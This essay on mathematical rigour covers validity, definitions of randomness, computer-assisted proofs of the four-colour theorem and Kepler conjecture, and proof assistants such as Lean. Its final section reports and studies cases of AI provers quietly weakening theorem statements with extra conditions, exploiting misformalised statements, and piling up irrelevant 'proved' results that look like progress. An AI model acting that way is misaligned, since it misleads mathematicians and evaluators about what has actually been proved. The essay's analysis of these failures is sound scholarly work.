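Let N mean "has no counterexample in the whole numbers". If we reinterpret the argument "everyone loves someone, so there is someone whom everyone loves" as being about whole numbers and "is less than", it becomes "every number is less than some number, so there is a number that every number is less than". The premise is true and the conclusion is false, so the argument isn't valid. It reverses the quantifiers, as in the confusion between pointwise and uniform convergence. One such counterexample makes an argument invalid,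 which gives the second premise.

The third premise follows from the proof of Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that any first-order argument without a counterexample in the whole numbers has a formal proof. The informal definition didn't say how large or strange a reinterpretation's collection of objects may be. The squeeze shows that this doesn't affect which first-order arguments are valid.

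Smith warns that the squeeze works only after we have chosen one way to make the notion of a good argument clearer and set aside objections to it. Before anyone had studied logic, there was no single notion of a good argument. The notion of validity used here lets us infer anything from "it is raining and it is not raining", and some logicians reject that because the conclusion may have nothing to do with the premises.

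*Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (Smith, 2010) argues that a similar method can informally prove the Church–Turing thesis, though Smith admits that this is a minority view. The first premise is easy, since a person can follow a Turing machine's table. The difficulty is finding an exact condition that every effective procedure must satisfy, which Turing tried to supply with his list.

### Random sequences and selection rules

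If a coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, we suspect something is wrong with it. Yet a fair coin is as likely to produce that sequence as any other sequence of a hundred tosses. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) describes how mathematicians tried to say what makes such a sequence look non-random.

In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed basing probability on "collectives", idealised infinite sequences of outcomes. For a fair coin, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the share of 1s must approach ½ both in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out. The rule may use the earlier terms to decide whether to select the next one, as a gambler decides whether to bet before seeing the next toss. The share of 1s in the sequence 010101… approaches ½, but the terms in even places are all 1s, so the sequence isn't a collective.

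Von Mises had to say which rules he allowed. If every rule counts, no sequence is a collective, because for any sequence there is a rule that selects exactly its 1s. Abraham Wald proved that collectives exist if the family of rules is countable, meaning that we can number the rules 1, 2, 3 and so on. In 1940 Church chose the computable rules. There are only countably many programs, so Wald's result applies, and the exact notion of computability made von Mises's definition precise.

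### Ville's sequence

The French mathematician Jean Ville had already published an objection in 1939. A simple case of Wald's construction shows the problem. Start with the rule "select every term that comes after a 1". As we write the sequence, we sort its places into selected and unselected ones. Within each group we write 0, 1, 0, 1 in turn. The result is

01 0011 0011 0011 …

The selected terms are 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so the sequence passes this test. It fails the test for the rule that selects each term after two consecutive 0s, because those terms are all 1. We could include that rule as well and start again with four groups of places, one for each combination of the two rules' decisions. If we add rules one at a time in this way, we can satisfy any countable family of them.

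However, each group begins with 0 and alternates, so the 1s never outnumber the 0s at any point in the sequence. Ville proved that, for any countable family of selection rules, some sequence passes them all even though its share of 1s never rises above ½. With a fair coin, the lead would almost certainly keep changing between heads and tails.

A gambler can exploit the bias. In the sequence above, the numbers of 0s and 1s are equal after 2, 6, 10, … tosses, and the next term is always 0. Someone who stakes everything on 0 at those moments doubles their money every four tosses. In general, there are two cases:

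- If the lead of 0s over 1s grows without limit, a fixed bet on 0 at every toss wins an unlimited amount.
- Otherwise, from some point on there is a lowest lead that keeps recurring. Each time it recurs, the next toss must be 0, so the gambler can safely bet on it.

The gambler doesn't need to know which case applies or what the lowest lead is, because they can divide the starting money among countably many strategies, one for each possibility. Ville called a betting strategy a martingale if the gambler can't go into debt and the money held before each toss equals the average of what they would have after a 0 and after a 1. He proposed defining randomness by the failure of martingales instead of the failure of selection rules.

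Ville's objection didn't convince everyone immediately. The probabilist William Feller wrote in a review that he couldn't understand why Ville wanted to make the change. *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)* (2014) later defends von Mises on the grounds that he used a collective to assign probabilities to outcomes such as heads, never to whole sequences. On this view, the fact that a fair coin almost never produces Ville's sequence is no reason to reject the sequence. Bienvenu and Shen mention a milder defence, that von Mises listed only the properties needed to define probability. Both defences are reasonable readings of his aims, but they give up the claim that every collective is random in the ordinary sense.

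### Martin-Löf's tests

Another idea is to call a sequence random if it has every property that a fair coin produces with probability 1. No sequence meets this definition, because for any sequence x, "being different from x" is one of the required properties, and x lacks it. In 1966 the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf avoided the problem by requiring only those properties that a program can test.

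A Martin-Löf test has levels U₁, U₂, U₃, …, each a set of infinite binary sequences. A single program, given m, lists finite strings, and Uₘ contains every sequence that begins with one of them. The probability that a fair coin produces a sequence in Uₘ is at most 1/2ᵐ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every level, and it is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test.

For instance, let Uₘ contain the sequences with a 1 in each of the places 2, 4, …, 2m. This set has probability 1/2ᵐ. The sequence 010101… is in every Uₘ, so it fails the test. The sequence 01 0011 0011 … passes because its fourth term is 0, but it fails a different test, in which Uₘ contains every sequence that shares its first m terms. This test is legitimate because a program can generate those terms, and the same argument shows that the binary digits of π are not random either.

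Martin-Löf also proved that there is a universal test, which every non-random sequence fails. Claus-Peter Schnorr found an equivalent definition of randomness in terms of martingales. A later equivalent definition uses compression. Under it, a sequence is random if none of its initial segments can be produced by a program much shorter than the segment itself.

### The definitions that remain

Schnorr himself thought that Martin-Löf's definition was too strict. A Martin-Löf random sequence must resist some martingales that no program can fully calculate. A program can produce ever higher lower bounds on the gambler's money, but it may never reveal how close they are to the true amount. Schnorr saw no good reason to allow approximation from below and not from above. He therefore introduced two weaker notions:

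- A sequence is computably random if no computable martingale wins an unlimited amount on it.
- A sequence is Schnorr random if it passes every Martin-Löf test in which the probability of each level is itself computable.

One can also argue that Martin-Löf's definition counts too many sequences as random. Gregory Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a program halts if coin tosses supply its bits. As *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) recounts, Chaitin proved that Ω is Martin-Löf random and also Turing complete, which means that its digits contain enough information to tell which programs halt. Someone who thinks a random sequence should contain no useful information could therefore reject the definition.

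For decades, mathematicians hoped to answer Schnorr with a definition due to Andrei Kolmogorov and Donald Loveland. It allows only computable betting strategies, but the gambler may read the terms in any order and look at some without betting on them. If this definition had agreed with Martin-Löf's, Schnorr's complaint would have lost much of its force. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random, but Liu and Meng proved in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness* (November 2026) that the converse is false.

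Liu and Meng explain the difference between a test and a betting strategy with three terms whose sum is always even. A test can wait until it has all three and then check them. A gambler who knows where the three terms are can read two, work out the third and double their money by betting on it. But the gambler has to find the terms before reading the last one. Liu and Meng construct sequences that satisfy infinitely many systems of such equations. Each system has a short enough description that one Martin-Löf test detects them all, but no computable betting strategy can find enough of the equations in time.

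*Base dependence and lowness for Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) uses this result to show that Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness depends on the base in which a number is written, since some number is random in base 4 but not in base 2. Each base-4 digit represents two binary digits, so a gambler in base 4 always sees both together and can't look far ahead at one half of the binary digits before betting on the other half. Martin-Löf, computable and Schnorr randomness don't depend on the base. Lean has verified both the base dependence result and the earlier separation. Base dependence is a good reason not to use the Kolmogorov–Loveland definition for numbers, but it matters less for coin tosses, which don't require a choice of base.

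### Why logicians agreed on computability but not on randomness

| Evidence | Calculable functions | Random sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Clear examples | Turing showed that his machines can calculate π, e and many other familiar numbers | The modern definitions all reject 010101… and Ville's sequences |
| Convergence | Very different definitions pick out the same functions | Martin-Löf's definition has several equivalents, but other natural definitions differ from it |
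| First principles | Turing analysed what a person can do by rote | Some people start from typical behaviour and others from unpredictability |
| Counterexamples | Logicians have accepted none against Turing's definition | Ville's sequences count against selection rules, but no counterexample to Martin-Löf's definition has general acceptance |
| Fruitful theorems | The unsolvability of the Entscheidungsproblem and a general form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem | The universal test and many results about individual sequences |

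Clear examples helped mathematicians rule out bad definitions of randomness, but mathematicians can't use them to choose among the definitions that remain. Those definitions disagree only about sequences that take an elaborate construction to find, and hardly anyone has firm intuitions about such sequences. Mathematicians can't choose by fruitfulness either, because more than one of the definitions has led to useful theorems.

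Convergence is stronger evidence for computability than for randomness because computability has no serious competing definitions that disagree. The evidence for Martin-Löf's definition of randomness would look similar only if we counted its equivalents and ignored Schnorr's definitions. The difference also shows up if we try to apply Kreisel's squeezing argument for validity to randomness. Suppose that every Martin-Löf random sequence is random, and that every random sequence is computably random. To complete the argument, we would need a theorem that every computably random sequence is Martin-Löf random, but Schnorr proved that this is false. Replacing computable randomness with Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness, which is closer to Martin-Löf's definition, doesn't complete the argument either, because Liu and Meng have now shown that some Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequences are not Martin-Löf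 random.

The lack of counterexamples to the Church–Turing thesis is good evidence for it, but less decisive than Turing's analysis. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich have pointed out that Newtonian mechanics lasted much longer than the thesis has before physicists found it was wrong. Turing's analysis gives a reason to expect that no counterexample will appear, and there is no comparably strong argument for a definition of randomness.

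### Whether there was an exact notion to find

The search for a correct definition assumes that the informal notion already had a definite meaning. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most ordinary words have what he called open texture, meaning that their use so far doesn't settle how to apply them in every new case. *Open Texture and Analyticity* discusses one of his examples, an animal that seems to be a cat but then does something no cat has ever done. Our past use of "cat" doesn't determine whether we should call it an extraordinary cat or a new species.

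Waismann thought that mathematical terms had no open texture. Shapiro disagrees and argues that "polyhedron" and "computable" once did. In the 1930s it wasn't settled whether a computable function had to be practical to calculate. Ackermann's function, for example, has values that nobody could ever write out, even for small inputs. It also wasn't settled how to treat functions that have no value for some inputs. The modern definition lets a program run forever in those cases, but Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley argue that the program should stop and report that there is no value. Shapiro thinks that earlier usage didn't settle the matter and that the modern choice proved fruitful. Following Waismann, he thinks the question of whether the meaning of "computable" changed is too blurred to ask.

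Gödel, by contrast, thought that the sharp concept had existed all along and that Turing's work had allowed people to perceive it clearly. He said that nobody who understood the question and knew Turing's definition could choose a different concept.

Smith's position is between these two and fits the evidence better. Several decisions came before Turing's analysis, such as ignoring limits on time and paper, and someone interested in practical computing could reasonably have decided otherwise. But once people had made those decisions, they had no further choice about which functions counted as computable. Shapiro can accept much of this, since he says the modern notion is arguably free of open texture. In *Open Texture and Mathematics*, Shapiro and Roberts (2021) likewise connect mathematics' resistance to open texture with its demand for proof and rigour.

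For randomness, the objection is harder to answer. Mathematicians have fixed the setting, infinite sequences of fair coin tosses, and have restricted the tests to those that a program can carry out in some sense. Several definitions remain, and they differ slightly in what a program may do. A first-principles argument for one of them may yet appear, as Turing's did after Gödel had rejected Church's proposal. For now, mathematicians state which definition a theorem uses. Liu and Meng point out that the choice now matters for existing results, because some assume Martin-Löf randomness and others need only the weaker Kolmogorov–Loveland kind.

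## Accepting proofs that no person can check: the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Turing's machines of 1936 modelled what a person could do by rote, given enough paper and time. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, announced a proof of the four-colour theorem in which a computer had done more rote work than any person could repeat. Mathematicians disagreed about whether to accept it, and in 1998 a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns packing balls, raised the same problem on a larger scale.

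### How the four-colour proof works

The four-colour theorem is the result that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that meet only at single points may have the same colour. Francis Guthrie suggested it in 1852 after colouring a map of England's counties.

Suppose the theorem is false, and take a map with as few countries as possible among those that need five colours. We can assume that three countries meet at every corner, so 3V = 2E. Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 then gives 2E = 6F − 12. Since 2E is the total number of sides of all the countries, the average country has fewer than six sides, so at least one has five or fewer.

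Gonthier's *Formal Proof* presents the modern proof as a refinement of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof. Kempe tried to show that the smallest map that can't be coloured with four colours can't contain a country with five or fewer sides. If a country has three sides, erasing one of its borders gives a smaller map, which can be coloured with four colours. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, so at least one is left for it.

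A country with four sides may have neighbours coloured red, blue, green and yellow, in that order. Kempe followed the chain of red and green countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping the two colours along it makes red available. If it does, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow along the chain that starts at the blue neighbour makes blue available. With five sides Kempe needed two swaps, and the first can break a chain that the second relies on. Percy Heawood noticed this error eleven years later.

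Later mathematicians replaced the five-sided country with larger groups of countries, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if the smallest map needing five colours can't contain it. The simplest test is to check that every colouring of the ring of countries around it extends inwards, if necessary after some of Kempe's swaps. A ring of 6 countries has 31 essentially different colourings, and a ring of 14 has 199,291. A set of configurations is unavoidable if the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, the smallest map can't exist, and the theorem is true.

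Heinrich Heesch's method for proving that a set is unavoidable is called discharging. Each country with k sides gets a charge of 6 − k, and the charges add up to 6F − 2E, which is 12. Moving charge between countries doesn't change the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge.

For example, let every pentagon give a fifth of its charge to each neighbour with seven or more sides. Suppose that no pentagon borders another pentagon or a hexagon. Every pentagon and every hexagon then ends with 0. At most half of the neighbours of a country with k sides are pentagons, so a country with seven or more sides ends with at most 6 − k + k/10, which is negative. The total can't be 12, so the smallest map must contain a pentagon next to a pentagon or a hexagon. Nobody could show that these pairs are reducible, so the actual proof needed larger configurations and more complicated rules.

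Appel and Haken used 487 discharging rules. According to Wilson, a historian of the problem, they examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, while programs they wrote with John Koch tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility. Their 1976 preprint listed 1,936 reducible configurations, and the version published in 1977 listed 1,482. The computer work took about 1,200 hours. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take about five years of full-time work.

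The proof was easier to repair than its size suggests. If the computer couldn't show within a fixed time that a configuration was reducible, Appel and Haken replaced it with others. Appel's daughter Laurel read 700 pages of the working and found about 800 mistakes, mostly misprints. She corrected all but fifty herself, and the rest took five days to fix.

### The part done by hand

Appel recalled that in one early audience, people over forty couldn't believe a proof by computer, while people under forty couldn't believe one with 700 pages of hand calculations (quoted in Secco and Pereira, *Proofs Versus Experiments*, 2017).

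The younger group's doubts turned out to be better founded. Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student, checked about 40 per cent of the discharging argument for his master's thesis and found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct. In 1998, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that, as far as he knew, nobody had independently checked all of the supposedly hand-checkable part.

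Robin Thomas, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders and Paul Seymour had tried to check Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. They gave up after a week and spent a year finding their own proof, published in 1997. It has the same structure as Appel and Haken's, but needs only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They used a computer for the discharging as well as for reducibility, because they trusted it more than hand-checking in a long argument. Anyone could download their programs and run them on a home computer in a few hours.

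### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem had changed what "proof" means. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument, mathematicians had expected a proof to be convincing, formalisable and surveyable, meaning that a person can read and check it as a whole. Appel and Haken's proof is not surveyable. We accept the computer's part because we trust the machine, and that trust depends on empirical facts about how machines behave. Running the program was therefore a kind of experiment, and mathematicians know the theorem partly from experience. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics could no longer claim to use only proofs, or to be more certain than any natural science.

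Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A mathematician's long argument doesn't become a different kind of proof when another mathematician can't follow it, and the same applies when nobody can follow a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that calculation has an empirical side but denied that this was new, since people who calculate by hand rely on their memory and attention. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that a theorem proved by computer isn't known by deduction alone, but pointed out that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's.

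Some of the disagreement arises because Tymoczko used the word "surveyable" loosely. O. Bradley Bassler later distinguished local surveyability, the ability to check every step, from global surveyability, the ability to see why the steps together prove the theorem. A person can see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the four-colour theorem, so the proof lacks only local surveyability.

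Tymoczko was right that belief in the four-colour theorem rests partly on trust in machines. It doesn't follow that the theorem is less certain than others, and the mistake Schmidt found is evidence against that conclusion because it was in the part done by hand. But running a program again isn't a strong check. As Gonthier points out, the usual cause of a "computer error" is a programmer's mistake, which will recur on every run.

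### The Kepler conjecture and its referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs. That arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998.

The proof of the Kepler conjecture first reduced the problem to a single ball and its near neighbours. Any counterexample would give a network of neighbouring balls with special properties, called a tame graph. One program listed all the tame graphs. Other programs eliminated them one at a time by showing that no real arrangement of balls could satisfy the necessary inequalities.

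A computer rounds its numbers, so evaluating an inequality at many points wouldn't prove it. Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each quantity. Suppose we want to prove that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. On that interval arctan x is at most 1.11, so the difference is at least 1 − 1.11 = −0.11, which doesn't prove that it is positive. If we cut the interval at 1.5, arctan x is at most 0.99 on the left half, so the difference there is at least 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. On the right half it is at least 1.5 − 1.11 = 0.39. The proof of the Kepler conjecture needed about a thousand inequalities, some with six variables.

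The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that they worked for years until they were exhausted and quit. According to Jeffrey Lagarias's account, quoted in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the referees checked many specific claims and found each essentially correct. This gave them "a strong degree of conviction" that the approach was right, but they could not certify every step.

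The proof was published anyway, and the full version appeared in 2006. The *Annals* editors also announced that for such papers they might not check the computer part line by line, but would examine how the authors had guarded against errors. This was a reasonable response to the evidence, since errors are probably rare if many spot checks succeed. But a single missed case can invalidate a proof by exhaustion, and spot checks are unlikely to find it.

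### How a proof assistant works

Hales wanted to bypass referees altogether. In 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to have proof assistants check the whole proof. A proof assistant works in three stages:

1. The user writes the definitions and the statement of the theorem in a formal language.
2. Someone or something builds a proof object, a complete record of the inferences. It doesn't matter whether a person, a search program or an AI system builds it.
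3. A small program called the kernel compares every inference with a fixed list of rules, and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

Lean dates from 2013, when its creator, Leonardo de Moura, released it as open-source code, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. In English, a short Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even would read:

1. *Definition.* A number n is even if there is a number k such that n = k + k.
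2. *Statement.* For all whole numbers a and b, if a is even and b is even, then a + b is even.
3. *Proof.* Take any such a and b. Choose r with a = r + r, and s with b = s + s.
4. Use r + s as the number that the definition requires.
5. It remains to show that a + b = (r + s) + (r + s). Substitute for a and b, then rearrange.

"Rearrange" is a command to a helper program, which finds the necessary steps from basic facts about addition. If the user had written r + s + 1 in line 4, the equation in line 5 would be false and the helper would fail. If a faulty helper produced a bad proof object, the kernel would reject it, so users don't have to trust the helpers.

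In Lean and the older system Coq, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel checks that each function receives the right kind of input, much as other programming languages prevent adding a number to a word. HOL Light, the main system in Flyspeck, doesn't normally keep proof objects, but it gives similar protection by letting only the kernel create theorems.

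### Two formal proofs

Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, began in 2000 by proving that part of the 1997 four-colour code was correct. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had correctly described what the code was supposed to do. He therefore formalised the entire theorem in Coq, finishing in 2005.

Gonthier used the ability of Coq's kernel to calculate. The kernel works out that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number, so a proof that 4 = 4 is also a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Gonthier wrote a program that tests configurations, and proved once that every configuration that passes is reducible. Coq then ran the program on each of the 633 configurations. A test with 20 million cases takes only a couple of lines in the written proof. This method also protects against programming mistakes, which rerunning the old code does not, because a faulty test would have made the general proof fail.

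Flyspeck was finished in 2014, after about 20 person-years of work, and produced roughly half a million lines of code. Its treatment of the inequalities shows how a proof assistant can use untrusted software. For example, suppose x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. If we write y for x², the first condition becomes x + y ≤ 3, and the second implies y ≥ 4. But adding x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4 gives x + y ≥ 6, so no x satisfies both conditions. In larger systems, each inequality must be multiplied by a suitable number before they are added. Ordinary software found these multipliers, and HOL Light only had to do the multiplication and addition, which it did for 43,078 systems. The harder inequalities, which needed interval arithmetic, took about 5,000 processor-hours.

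The project corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the original proof of a result called the main estimate. Another was a bug in the program that listed the tame graphs. By luck the original calculation never ran the faulty code, but the bug caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs. The referees had been right to trust the approach without certifying the details.

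Flyspeck verified the Kepler conjecture, but not the 1998 proof of it. Hales had rewritten the argument, with a different way of dividing up space and entirely new inequalities, so he and his colleagues say they can't claim that the original is free of errors.

### What still has to be trusted

- **The axioms.** HOL Light has three. Users can add more, and anything at all would follow from a contradictory set, so an auditor has to check the list.
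- **The kernel.** HOL Light's is a few hundred lines long, and experts have studied it closely. Mark Adams also replayed the main part of Flyspeck in a separate system, HOL Zero. Hales and colleagues consider HOL Light "more reliable by orders of magnitude" than peer review, which is plausible, though they give no measurement.
- **The hardware and supporting software.** A processor or compiler can fail. Radboud University repeated the 5,000-hour calculation on other machines and got identical results.
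- **The statement.** The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement means what its authors intended.

The statement of Kepler's conjecture is short enough for a person to check. The conjecture is that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, at most πr³/√18 + cr² of their centres lie within distance r of a fixed point. A ball of radius r has r³ times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so dividing the count by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r tends to 0 as r grows.

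Gonthier took similar care with the four-colour theorem. His first version depended on about 5,000 lines of specialised definitions. He then proved a version that needs only about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers.

Flyspeck's weakest point was also a statement, the list of tame graphs. The list came from a different proof assistant, Isabelle, and a person translated the result into HOL Light, which accepted it without proof. Referees of computer-checked papers would still have to check that the formal statement matched the claim in the paper, although Lehalle quotes a 2018 prediction by the mathematician André Joyal that they would only have to decide whether a result was interesting.

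Tymoczko's point therefore still applies to formal proofs, since believing one means believing that a machine worked correctly. But mathematicians now trust a small program that many people use on many different proofs, so its faults have far more chances to show up than those of a program written for one theorem.

### The conventions that made such proofs acceptable

Few theorems get twenty years of formalisation work. For most computer-assisted proofs, mathematicians settled on the less laborious conventions of publishing the code and separating the calculations from the rest of the argument. The 1997 four-colour paper, for example, relies on the computer for exactly two clearly stated results. A sceptical reader can study the paper's programs or write new ones, and the rest of the paper is ordinary mathematics.

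Independent programs are better than reruns because two programmers are less likely to make the same mistake. Hales and Ferguson wrote separate versions of their code and compared the results. Appel had argued in 1984 for "an easily replicable proof", in which worried readers could program the calculation themselves. Klowden and Tao add the convention of publishing extra data and "checksums" so that readers can test whether the output is reasonable.

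In their view, these conventions moved mathematics towards the natural sciences, where well-designed experiments count as evidence alongside theory. The comparison fits how mathematicians came to trust the calculations, by replicating them, but it fits less well with what the calculations establish. An experimenter usually tests a sample and generalises, whereas the 633 configurations are all the cases that the proof requires. If the computer handled each of them correctly, nothing remains to be inferred. Gonthier's proof and Flyspeck partly return to the older standard, because they require the computer to prove that it handled the cases correctly.

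## Checking that a formal proof proves the intended statement

Formalising the Kepler conjecture took about 20 person-years. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Anthropic's AI took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody has to read all those lines if a kernel accepts them, but someone still has to read the final theorem statement to check that it is the intended one.

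Statement fidelity is the match between a formal statement and the claim its author intended. A misformalisation is a formal statement that means something else. Even a correct proof of a misformalised statement can leave the original question open.

### How a formal statement goes wrong

Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so this statement is false. Klowden and Tao point out that an AI system could use such a solution to produce a certified proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Adding the condition that a, b and c are positive fixes the statement.

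Division causes a less obvious problem. Mathematicians treat 5/0 as meaningless, but a Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean's designers let x/0 equal 0. This creates no contradiction, because the usual rules of division require a nonzero denominator, but it can change what a statement means. For example, the claim "if a/b = 0, then a = 0" is true in ordinary mathematics, where readers assume that b isn't zero, but false in Lean, since 5/0 = 0 and 5 isn't 0. A false claim can also become true, such as the claim that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, which holds in Lean for x = 0.

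Lean has other defaults of this kind. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and the real square root of a negative number is 0. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) describes an AI agent that wrote 12^(1/7) to mean the seventh root of 12, about 1.43. Lean interpreted 1/7 as whole-number division, which gives 0, so the expression equaled 12⁰, or 1.

The kernel can't detect any of these mistakes because it receives only the formal statement and the proof object, not the English version of the theorem. The faulty version of Fermat's theorem is a well-formed formal statement, even though it is false.

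A formal statement that is too weak is harder to notice than a false one. Repeated failure to prove a false statement may lead someone to recheck it, but a statement that is too weak can still be proved. For example, √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2 whenever a and b are not negative. Mickus and Petkevičius consider what happens if an AI agent adds the conditions a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1. The new statement is true and easy to prove, but it excludes every pair with a number below 1. The worst case is a set of contradictory conditions, from which any conclusion follows.

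Some weakened statements are hard to spot even for a careful reader. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a project on sets of whole numbers without evenly spaced triples. The main theorem requires a single constant c that works for every set. The Lean version introduces c after the set, so c may depend on the set. The same reversal of quantifiers separates pointwise from uniform convergence.

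### How often it happens

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, formalised the statements, but not the proofs, of the main theorems of 50 papers that the journal had published since 2020. The work took ten months, and they reviewed each statement by hand for faulty edge cases and missing conditions. They then had two AI models search for misformalisations in three audits, and checked the findings themselves.

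For 32 of the 50 papers, the audits found nothing of mathematical significance. For 11, they found mistakes in the formalisation. For the other 7, the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false as printed. Most of these gaps were trivial. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound that contains the logarithm of a size ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails, because the quantity it is supposed to bound is positive. The authors evidently assumed that ℓ is at least 2.

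Specialists who were trying to be careful got more than a fifth of the statements wrong at first, and most of these were easy statements, for which Lean's library already had all the definitions. Nobody knows how many errors both the reviewers and the AI models missed. But by October 2, 2026, other teams had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 corrected statements, so those 40 are not false, though some could still be weaker than intended.

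The informal statement can also be ambiguous. Browning and colleagues found that authors in some fields write "solution" of a differential equation, or "Fourier transform", without saying which of several standard meanings they intend. When Browning and colleagues couldn't tell, they asked the authors.

They also report that FormalConjectures, a public collection of mostly open problems, had 3,604 formal statements and 511 merged corrections of misformalisations. That is about one correction for every seven statements. The actual error rate could be lower or higher, because some statements may have needed several corrections and others may still be wrong. Formal statements of open problems are also harder to test than those of theorems, because nobody has a proof to try out on them.

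Faulty statements also distort measurements of AI. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined five sets of Lean problems used to test AI provers. They wrote programs to detect possible faults, such as division without a condition that the denominator isn't zero. The programs produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the five sets, with about 10,000 problems. Most findings are only warnings, and some faults are counted several times because the versions overlap. For 398 findings, however, the programs also produced a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong.

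Ammanamanchi and colleagues then corrected 20 problems with proven faults. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, which were impossible, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak instead make a prover look better than it is. For example, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved Paul Erdős's problem 124 in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the discrepancy until Aristotle produced a trivial proof.

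### A complete proof of the wrong thing

Mickus and Petkevičius propose giving each formal theorem two scores, one for how complete its proof is and one for how faithfully its statement expresses the original claim. They tried this on an online campaign to find ways of multiplying n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps. The campaign had ten target theorems, and its website marked five of them "Proved". All five proofs were complete, but only three established the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed numerical values.

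They also watched an AI agent work on one of the unproved targets. It produced 21 correct theorems, but none was a step toward proving the target. For several turns it proved facts about a data layout that the algorithm didn't use, because it had misunderstood what the number 1,152 counted. The audit covered one campaign and had one auditor, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that the number of proved theorems can rise without any progress on the problem.

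Something similar happened with OpenAI's October release. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never described the code as a proof of the main theorems, but a reader who knew only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it was.

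A formal statement can also differ from the intended one in a single condition. Mickus and Petkevičius cite work by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen on an AI formalisation of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean version changed the original assumptions about derivatives. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also proved that checking whether a translation preserves meaning is undecidable in general. As with the Entscheidungsproblem, no program can give the right answer in every case, although people and programs can still settle many cases.

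### Whether AI systems can check the statements

The audits of the *Annals* theorems worked well, finding 11 mistakes that human reviewers had missed. An earlier project went less well. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) built a Lean library of about 30,000 lines on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a program can generalise from examples. People planned the proofs, and an AI agent using Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the details.

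Three false statements remained after several rounds of the AI's own review. One of them used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve. That works if the curve only falls and the rectangle is as high as the curve's starting point, but this curve could also rise. For example, x(1 − x) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a rectangle as high as the curve at either end has area 0, while the area under the curve between those points is 1/6.

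The agent kept reporting that it couldn't finish the proofs and suggested increasingly drastic reorganisations, but it never concluded that the statements were false. A person discovered this by constructing counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues now recommend that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and check it again if proof attempts repeatedly fail. Checking after repeated failures doesn't help with statements that are too weak, because their proofs succeed.

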